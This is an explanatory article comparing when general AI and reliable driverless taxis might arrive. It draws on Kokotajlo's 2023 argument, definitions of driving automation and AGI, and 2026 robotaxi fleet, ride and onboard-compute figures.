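# Whether general AI could arrive before reliable autonomous driving

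## The claim and the definitions it depends on

An autonomous car drives itself on ordinary roads. An artificial general intelligence (general AI, or AGI) is an AI system that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. People usually expect autonomous cars to come first, because driving is only one of the many skills that general intelligence includes. As Bouchard (2023) describes this expectation in *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, driving looks like a narrow domain that needs far less reasoning than general AI does, so engineers should solve it fairly early on the way from AI that plays video games to AI that does almost everything.

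Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, had defended the opposite order four months earlier. He published his post *AGI is easier than robotaxis* on 13 August 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about advanced AI takes place, and said he wrote it in an hour. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers on ordinary roads with no human driver inside. The alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a very tentative guess in the same direction in 2021, but Kokotajlo's post gave reasons that readers can check one at a time.

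### The argument of the 2023 post

Kokotajlo considered two ways either technology could arrive. Companies could build it directly, or they could first build AI that does AI research and then use that AI to build whatever they wanted next.

On the direct route, Kokotajlo saw two large advantages for general AI, the first of which is size. The neural network that drives a car has to run on the car's own computer. By his rough estimate, a network with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) would add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of a Tesla and cut its range by 6%, and he ruled out a hundredfold increase for at least a decade. A language model such as GPT-4 runs in a data centre, where its developer can make it bigger by buying and connecting more chips. Kokotajlo attributed roughly half of past progress in AI to added computing power, so he considered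 the limit on a car's network a serious handicap. He compared the size of a Tesla's network to that of an ant's brain, and saw reasons to doubt that a network so small could drive as well as a person, however long it trained.

General AI's other advantage is that its mistakes would usually do less harm. A robotaxi that makes a mistake may kill someone, so its maker has to aim for this to almost never happen. Most mistakes in a general AI's work, such as a typo in code or an oddly worded message, need only a correction and perhaps an apology. Kokotajlo thought we would already have robotaxis if cars and people simply bounced off each other, as in a video game. He added that a company that wants a million driverless cars on the road must satisfy officials who fear deaths, whereas in 2023 a company that built a general AI and connected it to the internet did not even have to report it.

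Kokotajlo then looked for an equally strong reason to expect robotaxis first, and found only an argument from counting. Suppose that driving takes N skills and general AI takes M, with M much larger than N. Each goal requires its hardest skill, and the longer list probably contains the harder one. If the two lists had no skill in common and the difficulty of every skill were drawn from the same distribution, the chance that the hardest skill of all belonged to general AI would be M/(M+N), which is 95% for 5 driving skills and 95 others. The weak point is the assumption of a shared distribution. If small networks and lethal errors make each driving skill harder than it would otherwise be, the number of skills is not enough to determine which goal is harder. Kokotajlo was not confident that he had an answer to the argument. His main reply was that a smaller set of skills would be enough to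 speed up AI research, which would change the course of events before machines had all M.

He thought the indirect route was more likely. In this route, AI systems take over most of the work of designing, training and testing AI systems, which speeds up research, and the resulting systems build general AI, robotaxis or both. He could find no task in AI research that seemed harder than driving safely, though he allowed that forming new concepts might be. The owners of these research systems would then choose which product to build first, and he expected them to choose general AI because the incentive is larger and there is less red tape. This part of the argument does not depend on the claim in the post's title, since general AI could be the harder problem and still arrive first if more people wanted it sooner.

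The post was poorly received, and Kokotajlo added a note saying how he should have phrased it. He wrote that people assume general AI is a grand challenge far beyond everyday technology such as self-driving cars, and that they assume this because it is exciting, without thinking through what makes each problem difficult. This weaker claim removes one reason to be confident that self-driving cars will come first, but it does not establish that general AI will. After a reader showed him in the replies that the distance covered by one company's driverless cars was growing about tenfold a year, he wrote that robotaxis were advancing faster than he had thought and that it was unclear to him which would come first.

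Bouchard started from the opposite side of the question and reached a partly similar list. Of six reasons why the ordinary expectation might mislead, Bouchard found the car's limited onboard computer the most plausible, but wondered why Tesla did not try filling a car's trunk with processors. Bouchard also thought it highly plausible that driving is close to an AGI-level problem, and dismissed the idea that robotics in general might be too hard for an otherwise general AI as special pleading. When *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?* was also posted on LessWrong, Kokotajlo answered that his own post had already replied to it. He said his main argument was the onboard computer, and that two others were weaker: driving data for training is scarce, and cars cannot learn by crashing.

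### What counts as a self-driving car

The common vocabulary for driving automation comes from the engineering standards body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system assists with steering or speed, and a Level 2 system assists with both while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no one ready to take over as long as the car stays within stated limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits.

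Nearly all the argument about which will come first concerns the top two levels of driving automation. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, describes a Level 4 system as fully responsible for driving within limited service areas, and a Level 5 system as responsible in all conditions and on all roads. Level 4 limits can concern traffic, speed or the type of road as well as geography, according to ANSI (2018), the American standards institute. Taken literally, the Level 5 description sets a standard no human driver meets, since nobody can drive through every blizzard. Bouchard used a less strict and more sensible definition, a car that can drive wherever and whenever a typical human driver could.

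SAE International defines the levels by the roles that a car's designers expect the person and the system to play. Popular accounts sometimes add other features, such as equipment. J.D. Power's *The Six Levels of Autonomous Driving, Explained* describes a Level 5 car as one without any controls for the people inside. Under SAE's definition, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Similarly, a Level 4 car that crashes every week is still a Level 4 car, though a bad one. A car's level therefore doesn't indicate whether it drives reliably, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether self-driving "works".

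Kokotajlo counted rides instead of using the levels. By his definition, robotaxis have arrived when at least a million fairly normal taxi rides a day take place with no human watching, ready to take over. "Fairly normal" excludes rides through special tunnels like those of the Boring Company, Elon Musk's tunnelling firm. When a reader asked why a million, Kokotajlo said he had not chosen the number with much care. He wanted a sign that robotaxis had become an ordinary profitable business, without the catch that had undermined earlier announcements. The threshold is high. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 2,000 cars in its US commercial fleet in August 2025, according to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum under *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*. Each car in a fleet of that size would have had to make 500 trips a day to reach a million.

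The clause about a human watching is less precise than the number. A safety monitor, who sits in the car and can stop it or take the wheel, clearly breaks the condition. Remote assistance, in which company staff help a driverless car over a network when it is stuck or its software cannot determine how to proceed, is harder to classify. Bouchard wrote in December 2023 that every autonomous driving project still needed either a driver in the seat or people on call to give such help. One LessWrong reader thought that these staff resemble a roadside breakdown service, which nobody would count as driving. Another replied that workers at Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, stepped in much too often for the comparison to hold. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) reports that the standard's revision that year introduced terms for remote support and clarified the distinction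 between Levels 3 and 4.

### What counts as general AI

Definitions of general AI vary more widely than definitions of a robotaxi. Kokotajlo's remote-worker definition, whose wording he credits to the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, requires a program that can replace any human remote worker and beat the best humans at every important task remote workers do. The word "every" makes this demanding. A program as skilled as an average accountant, programmer and lawyer would already change the economy, but it would not meet the definition. The definition doesn't include physical work, so it does not explicitly require the ability to drive.

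One reader of the post objected that "a human remote worker" is vague, because it could mean a call-centre employee who follows a script and passes hard cases to a supervisor, or anyone at all. The reader suggested judging office work as people judge robotaxis, by how much of a given job gets done and how little human intervention it needs. The suggestion has merit, because people seldom judge chatbots as strictly. A robotaxi company gets no credit for the 99% of a trip that goes well if a person has to rescue the car at the end.

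A weaker definition stands behind Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting site that now concerns what the site calls "weakly general AI". A single system has to do four things:

- pass as a person in a typed conversation, to the standard of a contest named the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a reader can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
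- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

None of these involves a car, a robot or a job. The condition on training data also has little to do with ability, since a model that answers every exam question correctly still fails it if the model has read a thousand old exams. A company may also choose not to disclose what its model has read. A forecast on this question is therefore partly a forecast of whether these particular conditions will be met.

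The least demanding definition requires only breadth. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post held that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, was already an AGI because it could answer questions on almost any subject. The reader considered it an unexpected kind of AGI because it had no drive to act and could not improve itself.

Other definitions are stricter than Kokotajlo's. A second Metaculus question, reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki, requires general robotic capabilities and success in a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine. Some definitions require a machine to do everything a human can do, including drive a taxi. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reasons this way when he writes that an AGI with human-level capabilities should certainly be able to drive a car.

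### Three meanings of "before"

Even with both definitions fixed, "before" can refer to a first demonstration, to reliable performance or to wide deployment. A first demonstration is a completed trip on a public road with nobody at the wheel. Reliable performance means a record over millions of miles that is comparable to that of human drivers, including in the many kinds of rare situations. Wide deployment means that people in most places can use the cars, which also requires factories, permits and fares that cover the costs. These stages can be many years apart. Chris Leong, replying to Bouchard, thought that self-driving cars already had fewer accidents than human drivers but that companies had to adapt them to each new city, which was expensive.

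General AI has the same stages. A laboratory could demonstrate a system that does any remote job once, under supervision. A reliable system would do those jobs without someone checking its work, and wide deployment would mean that employers had handed the jobs over to it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of Bouchard's question thought the gap between average and worst-case performance explained the whole puzzle. On this view, AI's average performance had improved very quickly while its worst errors persisted. Robotaxis need their worst case to be almost perfect, while creative and scientific work can tolerate many errors as long as some of the results are good.

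Much of the disagreement under Kokotajlo's post came from comparing the two technologies at different stages of development. A critic told him that robotaxis were already in service and AGI was nowhere close. Kokotajlo replied that one could equally point to GPT-4 as AGI, and that the critic would then list the ways it fell short of the AGI of science fiction, just as Waymo's San Francisco service fell short of the old dream of robotaxis. Each could make his case by counting a first demonstration as enough for one technology while requiring a finished product for the other.

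Kokotajlo's own two definitions are tilted in this way. The remote-worker definition describes what a program can do and sets no minimum number of users, whereas the million-rides test describes an industry at scale. General AI could therefore count as having arrived on the day it first ran in a laboratory, while a car that drove perfectly would not count until there were tens of thousands of copies of it. The definitions can be partly defended because software spreads faster than vehicles do, so the delay between ability and deployment is probably shorter for general AI anyway. But that difference comes from manufacturing and does not show that driving is the harder problem.

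The table shows how much of the disagreement depends on the choice of definitions.

| Driving milestone | General AI milestone | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 service in a limited area | Remote-worker definition | Settled: driving came first |
| Level 5 | Remote-worker definition | Open |
| Million-rides test | Remote-worker definition | Open; this is Kokotajlo's comparison |
| Million-rides test | Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | Open; none of the four conditions involves driving |
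| Million-rides test | Breadth alone, so that GPT-4 counts | Settled: general AI came first |
| Ability to drive as well as a person | Ability to do everything a person can | Fixed by definition: driving cannot come later |
| Million-rides test | Ability to do everything a person can | Open, since the ability to drive puts no cars on the road |

Under the top row's definitions, limited Level 4 driving arrived before general AI. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's carry passengers within mapped boundaries, although heavy rain may restrict or cancel service, as J.D. Power notes. Nobody has shown a program that beats the best people at every important remote task. According to NHTSA, consumers cannot buy a vehicle with Level 4 or Level 5 automation, so if "self-driving car" means one that a person can own and use anywhere, the question belongs to one of the open rows. The bottom two rows are easy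 to confuse. If general AI must include driving, it cannot exist before a machine that can drive, but it could still exist before a robotaxi industry does.

### Why forecasters care about the order

Forecasters use self-driving to check their sense of which tasks are hard, because many confident predictions about it have already failed. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the slow progress of self-driving cars, along with other things that had taken surprisingly long in his lifetime, had tempered his expectations for AI. He still put the chance of "truly crazy stuff" within ten years at 30% or more. He also noted that most people he had talked to in the self-driving field had thought a 30% chance by July 2023 was too high for their technology, whereas the AGI researchers he most respected thought a 30% chance by July 2033 was too low for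 theirs.

How far the delay in driving should lower anyone's estimate depends on how likely Level 5 was to remain unsolved in 2023 if general AI arrives by 2030 or 2035. Bouchard asked readers to supply this probability. Suppose a forecaster answers 10%, but 90% if general AI arrives later. The delay should then cut the forecaster's odds of early general AI to a ninth of what they were. If the answers are 80% and 90%, the odds barely change. People who see driving as a step toward general AI will give a first answer near 10%, while those who accept Kokotajlo's reasons for treating driving as unusually hard will give one closer to 80%.

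Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, gave a reason for the high figure that is unrelated to cars. When Bouchard wrote, the end of 2035 was twelve years away. Twelve years earlier, in December 2011, neural networks were a minor part of AI research, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped to change this, had not yet come out. A branch of the field could again grow from almost nothing in twelve years, so the absence of a milestone at the start of that period is weak evidence that it won't be reached by the end. Byrnes was arguing against confident scepticism, and he added that his argument did not justify confidently expecting general AI by 2035.

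The order also affects how much automation the public would see before general AI arrived. If reliable driving has to come first, driverless cars in most cities and unemployed taxi drivers would give governments and voters some years of clear warning. On Kokotajlo's indirect route, the decisive automation happens inside AI companies, where AI takes over writing code and running experiments. Someone who judged AI progress by the cars on the road could then see very little change until late in the process.

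## How close driverless taxis are to each definition

By late 2026, several companies ran Level 4 taxi services, but nobody ran a Level 5 service. Driverless taxis worldwide probably provided between 100,000 and 235,000 rides a day, compared with the million in Kokotajlo's test. The range is wide because much of the estimate comes from multiplying fleet sizes by a typical number of rides per car.

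### Waymo

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in the autumn of 2026, according to Understanding Robots, a website that covers the industry. That is twice the fleet it reported in August 2025. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, citing InsideEVs and Semafor, says the service operated in 15 cities in September, with more than half a million paid rides a week. That is more than 71,000 rides a day, or about 7% of a million.

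The cars are concentrated in a few places. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown that puts more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and a few dozen each in Denver, San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa. The service areas in that breakdown total roughly 1,600 square miles, about 0.05% of US land area. The service areas are growing quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October Waymo was adding that much coverage within a week.

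The best public record comes from California, where Waymo files figures with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026) analysed the filing for the third quarter of 2026 in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. It had at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day.

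September was a record month for Waymo, but its total of 4.08 million rides for the quarter was 3% below the previous quarter's. The total fell because Waymo averaged only about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, compared with 357,000 in September. Hubbard connects the dip with a pause in freeway driving that lasted more than two months. Waymo resumed freeway driving at the end of July and restored access gradually.

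According to the same filing, Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the quarter, 18% more than in the previous one, even though rides fell. They had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, cars may have been preparing for new territory, or the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. The data don't show which explanation is right. If the main reason is that the fleet outgrew demand, adding cars will not add rides in proportion, which matters for any forecast based on fleet size.

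Waymo's service is at Level 4 and well past a first demonstration. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It also cites the company's finding that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

Waymo's service does not meet Level 5, even by Bouchard's looser standard of a typical driver. During the freeway pause, its cars spent more than two months off roads that any licensed driver in San Francisco could use. Waymo also has people drive its cars to map a new city's streets before it opens the driverless service there, while a typical driver can move from Phoenix to Denver without such preparation.

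### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's robotaxis cover a large area in California, from San Jose in the south to Berkeley in the north-east, but every car has a safety driver behind the wheel. Understanding Robots notes that state regulators have so far required these drivers. Having a safety driver puts the cars at Level 2, and none of the rides counts towards Kokotajlo's million.

In Texas, by contrast, Tesla began driverless operation in January 2026. It started with a handful of cars in Austin, while the rest of its fleet there still carried a monitor in the passenger seat. It had around 25 driverless cars in April. By the autumn it had registered 578 vehicles for robotaxi service in the state, including 158 Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel and so cannot carry a conventional safety driver. The driverless fleet in Texas therefore numbered at least 158, and Tesla had a smaller but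 growing one in Florida.

Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis still have a short record. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported in July that Tesla's AI chief claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", where "notable" is Tesla's own word. Waymo had covered about 700 times that distance. At the rate El Español gives for people driving in Waymo's cities, human drivers would have had only one or two injury crashes in 380,000 miles, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence of whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

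Zoox, which builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel, is further from an ordinary taxi service. In San Francisco, people who are not on its list of invited riders go to a storefront, where they can take a free ride to one of about a dozen destinations. Its commercial service in Las Vegas also runs between fixed points such as hotels and the airport. These trips meet Level 4, but they barely fit the description "fairly normal taxi rides". The writer at Understanding Robots took rides with Waymo, Zoox and Tesla in San Francisco and found all of them close to flawless, but pointed out that this proves little. Companies are trying to beat human drivers, who go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so even a hundred perfect rides would not distinguish an excellent system from a dangerous one.

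### Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide

Three Chinese operators have fleets or services large enough to change the total. Baidu (2026) reports in its third-quarter results that its service Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and that its cars had covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the quarter. Fully driverless rides in Shenzhen, one of its largest markets, rose by about 170% from the previous quarter. Apollo Go was at an earlier stage in some of the 30 cities, including London, where it was still testing on open roads.

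Baidu's robotaxi summary gives no total number of rides, but the distance driven allows a rough estimate. Waymo's cars in California drove about 13 kilometres per completed ride, including those driven without passengers. At that ratio, Apollo Go's 34 million kilometres would correspond to about 2.6 million rides, or 28,000 a day. The true number could be higher if Apollo Go's passengers make shorter trips, or lower if its "autonomous" kilometres include driving with staff in the car.

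Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and planned to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the company's results filing. It had joined two service areas in Guangzhou into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres, close to nine times the area of San Francisco. WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) also reports daily rides per vehicle, which companies often leave out. Each of its robotaxis in China averaged 21 rides a day, with a maximum of 33.

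Multiplying those 21 rides by the number of cars that Pony.ai and WeRide own gives an upper estimate for the two companies. This is probably too high, because both companies have cars in places where they are still testing or carrying only invited passengers. In Zagreb, where Pony.ai began fully driverless trials in September, the company took almost seven months to complete several thousand trips.

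| Operator | Robotaxis | Rides a day | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | 71,000 to 96,000 | Weekly total for the low figure; California's 24 rides per car for the high one |
| Apollo Go | no figure used | about 28,000 | Distance covered, at Waymo's distance per ride |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | up to 58,000 | WeRide's 21 rides per car |
| WeRide | over 2,300 | up to 48,000 | Its own 21 rides per car |
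| Tesla | at least 158 without a driver | about 4,000 | California's 24 rides per car |

The high figures add up to about 234,000 rides a day. Waymo's low figure and Apollo Go's estimate alone add up to about 100,000. Kokotajlo's threshold is between four and ten times the current total, if rides with remote assistance count.

### What a remote assistant does

The SAE standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time over a network connection, while a remote assistant only gives advice and the car's software drives. For example, a car might stop at a lane blocked by roadworks and request permission to go around through the opposite lane. The assistant then looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. Waymo has described its system as remote assistance. News reports are often less precise. UA.News, for example, writes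 of operators who "remotely control" the cars in difficult situations.

When advice is not enough, the company sends somebody to move the car. Cruise said in 2023 that it had to do this about once a day.

A remote assistant cannot save the car from a mistake its software has not detected. The car usually contacts the assistant, and a collision would happen long before a person could look at the images and reply. A safety driver, by contrast, watches the road throughout and can brake when the software fails to detect a pedestrian. This difference is the best reason for saying that Waymo's service has no human "watching, ready to take over".

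The California figures support the same conclusion. Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter. Hubbard calculates a rate of 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. There were about four stops for every 100 rides, but many must have happened while the car was empty. If the stops were spread evenly over all miles, a passenger on an average trip of 4.25 miles would have had about a 2% chance of one.

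The number of assistants Waymo employs per car would help settle the matter, but the number of stops gives a rough estimate of their workload. The quarter's total comes to about 73 stops an hour across California. If each stop took one person five minutes, about six people would be busy on average, for more than 2,100 cars. Waymo would need more staff than that to cover shifts and rush hours, and its cars may also request help at other times. Even so, there would be several hundred cars for every busy assistant, too many for the staff to watch every car.

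There is still a case for the stricter reading. Without the assistants, cars in California would stop with no help available about 1,750 times a day in total. Some would eventually continue on their own, and others would block traffic. Needing people on call is a small catch of the kind Kokotajlo wanted his threshold to exclude. The rate of requests per mile was also the same in the second and third quarters, so the dependence was not visibly shrinking.

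On the whole, Waymo seems to satisfy the clause as Kokotajlo wrote it. Ordinary taxi companies have dispatchers, and airline pilots are still flying the plane when they ask controllers for instructions. The comparison would fail if Waymo's cars needed an answer every few minutes, as people came to suspect Cruise's did.

### How Cruise changed Kokotajlo's mind twice

In August 2023, the tenfold yearly growth of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, made Kokotajlo waver. If that growth continued, the total distance driven by Cruise's cars would approach a trillion miles by the end of 2027, about a third of the distance all American drivers cover in a year. The reader who had pointed out the trend called this projection wildly speculative and expected growth to slow before then. Kokotajlo had said that even a yearly doubling of the number of self-driving cars would change his mind. He calculated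 that they might reach his mark of a million rides a day in 2025.

The growth ended within three months. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company stopped its driverless service everywhere.

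In November the New York Times reported that Cruise had run 400 cars with 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that, according to two people familiar with its operations, workers intervened to help a car every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kokotajlo replied that, if these numbers were accurate, his original view had been correct after all. He wrote that a company with 1.5 employees per car, who operated it remotely whenever it got into trouble, was "not robotaxi material".

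Cruise disputed the impression the numbers gave more than the numbers themselves. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars used remote assistance for 2% to 4% of their driving time. He explained that the cars often opened a session before it was clear that they needed help. Many sessions ended before anyone looked, and others were confirmations that took seconds. The newspaper's figure of 1.5 operations staff per car may include people who clean, charge and retrieve vehicles, but Kokotajlo treated them all as remote operators.

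Even with these corrections, Cruise's cars requested help every 2.5 to 5 miles, 40 to 80 times as often as Waymo's did three years later (about every 200 miles). Some of that gap probably comes from differences in counting. Cruise's figure seems to include requests that the car resolved by itself, while the California filing counts stops in which Waymo's remote team helped a car. Cruise's figure also comes from unnamed insiders, while Waymo's comes from the company's report to its regulator. But the differences in counting would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If Kokotajlo's objection was to the rate of requests, it is much weaker against Waymo.

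General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). That is about 41,000 a day, whereas Kokotajlo had briefly expected a million a day that year.

### When a million rides a day might come

Waymo's growth can be extrapolated as Cruise's was, though from a much larger base. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. If the second figure is from March 2026, weekly rides grew about tenfold in 22 months. That is 3.32 doublings, or one every 22/3.32 = 6.6 months.

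A million rides a day is 7 million a week, 14 times as many as in March 2026. At that rate of growth, the 3.8 doublings needed would take about 25 months, so Waymo alone would pass the threshold in the spring of 2028.

Waymo's growth rate in California implies a much later date. Its service there grew by 50% in the year to September 2026. If the whole company kept growing at that rate from its half a million weekly rides that month, it would take about six and a half years to grow 14-fold (1.5^6.5 ≈ 14), reaching that level in early 2033. California is Waymo's most mature market, so its growth may understate what new cities will add, though those cities will eventually mature too.

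Waymo's growth since March 2026 is evidence against the faster trend. That trend would have taken the company to about 940,000 rides a week by September, but its public figure was still "more than half a million". Even if all 4,000 of its cars had been as busy as those in California, they would have provided only about 670,000. Growth from 500,000 to 670,000 in six months is about 80% a year. At that rate, Waymo would reach 7 million rides a week in the autumn of 2030, but the real pace may have been slower because 670,000 is a high estimate.

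Waymo's own plans are more ambitious. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that the company aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. At 24 rides per car per day, 20,000 cars would provide 480,000 rides a day. A million rides a day would take about 42,000 cars, which Waymo could have in the autumn of 2028 if the fleet kept growing at the percentage rate planned for 2027. The 2026 target looks difficult, because the fleet would have to double in the last weeks of the year. The 2028 estimate also assumes that 42,000 cars will each get as many rides as the 2,100 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where the share of empty miles is rising.

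The million rides in Kokotajlo's test can come from several companies, so counting the other operators brings the date forward. From the 100,000 to 234,000 rides a day in the table, the total would reach a million between the end of 2027 and late summer 2028 if it doubled every 6.6 months, or between 2030 and 2032 if it grew by 50% a year. Pony.ai and WeRide are growing faster than 50% a year. WeRide's robotaxi fleet rose by 26% in a single quarter, and Pony.ai's fare income rose by almost 400% in a year, though from a small base, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?*

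Morgan Stanley's forecast for China implies that the threshold is not very far away either. The bank estimates that the country could have a million robotaxis by 2035, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. At 21 rides each per day, fewer than 50,000 would be enough to reach it.

None of these dates is very certain, because a single accident can end a company's growth, as it did Cruise's. The range from late 2027 to 2033 still helps in judging which technology will arrive first. General AI could plausibly come before a million daily robotaxi rides if it arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2040, robotaxi growth would have to stop almost completely for general AI to come first.

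### What limits growth

The most visible limit is financial. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, puts the loss at $5.50 per dollar of revenue. That ratio covers the whole division, but Waymo is evidently not yet the ordinary profitable business that Kokotajlo had in mind.

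The Chinese companies report better figures per car. WeRide says its robotaxis in Guangzhou now earn more than they cost to run, and Pony.ai has reached the same point in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) notes that Pony.ai's calculation excludes head-office research, launches in new cities and expansion abroad. Pony.ai as a whole still loses money. Such losses can shrink as a fleet grows, because research costs about the same for 3,000 cars as for 30,000, and investors appear willing to wait. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, so a lack of cash is unlikely to limit its fleet over the next year or two.

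Cars and places to keep them take longer to obtain. Hyundai says it intends to build tens of thousands of robotaxis for Waymo, and vehicles from the Chinese maker Zeekr had begun to appear in three cities by the autumn. Each car needs sensors, a computer and a depot where staff can charge, clean and repair it. Lyft, which looks after Waymo's fleet in Nashville, opened an 80,000-square-foot depot there in October for a little over 100 cars. Its finance chief, Michael Brous, expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach meaningful scale. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that Brous cited hardware, regulation, operational difficulties and a public backlash against AI as reasons.

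Remote assistance looks like a smaller obstacle. At California's rate of four stops per 100 rides, a million rides a day would produce 40,000 stops. If each took five minutes, they would occupy an average of about 140 people at any time, though Cruise's rate would have required many more.

Permits limit where driverless taxis may operate, and they can hold back one company while another expands. California approved a large extension of Waymo's territory in August 2026. The area in Waymo's filings grew from five counties to 18, although the company said it would open the new parts gradually. Tesla still has to put a driver in every car in California. That rule is partly a judgement about capability, since Tesla has not yet produced a driverless record like Waymo's.

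Robotaxis' driving ability limits where they can operate more than how many rides they can give. A million rides a day is about 20 times what Waymo already provides in California. Operators could reach that number in the large, mostly warm cities where the cars already work, even if the cars never learn to handle snowstorms or unmapped country roads. They would need far more vehicles and passengers, but perhaps only moderately better software. Level 5 requires a car that can cope nearly anywhere, regardless of fleet size, so adding taxis in Phoenix would not show that it had been reached.

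## Model size and the computer in the car

Kokotajlo's argument about the car's onboard computer has three premises and a conclusion:

- AI systems become more capable as developers enlarge their networks and spend more computation on them.
- A driving network has to run on the car's own computer, and space, price, heat and battery power keep that computer small.
- General AI runs in a data centre, where its developer can keep adding chips.
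- General AI can therefore improve faster than driving can.

Even if all of this is true, robotaxis could still come first, provided a network that fits in a car is large enough to drive well. Kokotajlo's comparison with an ant's brain does little to rule this out. He wrote that ants "bump into things all the time", but an ant loses little by bumping into a twig, so its clumsiness is weak evidence of what a brain that size could learn.

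### Power and delay

A simple example gives about the same loss of range that Kokotajlo estimated for a network ten times larger. An electric car with a 75 kWh battery that uses 7.5 kW at a steady 30 mph can drive for ten hours, or 300 miles. If a bigger computer draws another 500 W, the total rises to 8 kW and the range falls to 281 miles, about 6% less.

The example also shows why he ruled out a hundredfold increase. If power rises in proportion to the size of the network and a tenfold increase adds 500 W, a hundredfold increase adds 5.5 kW, and the car would run out of charge after 173 miles. More efficient chips reduce the loss of range over time, but slow traffic increases it, because the computer draws the same power while the car covers less ground.

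The car cannot avoid the problem by sending its camera images to a large model in a data centre. At 60 mph it covers 2.7 m in a tenth of a second and 54 m in two seconds. A remote model that took two seconds to receive the images, process them and reply would be too slow for braking, even if the connection never dropped. Waymo's driving system therefore runs entirely onboard and makes decisions within milliseconds, according to the company's *A look under our trunk* (2026). Remote assistance works because delay matters much less once a car has stopped.

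### What fits in a car

Tesla provides the best evidence for Kokotajlo's argument. From 2019 it sold cars with a computer called HW3 and told buyers the cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In April 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said HW3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised. Roughly 4 million cars need a new computer, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026).

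Musk blamed memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read from memory. HW3 has an eighth of the bandwidth of its successor, AI4. A processor has to read a network's parameters every time it runs the network, so bandwidth limits how large the network can be and how often it can run. Electrek puts AI4's bandwidth at about 384 GB per second. At that rate, a network of 4 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, could run at most 96 times a second on AI4 and 12 times a second on HW3. A car with HW3 would travel 2.2 m between runs at 60 mph. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts AI4's bandwidth at only 224 GB per second, which would lower these limits by about 40%.

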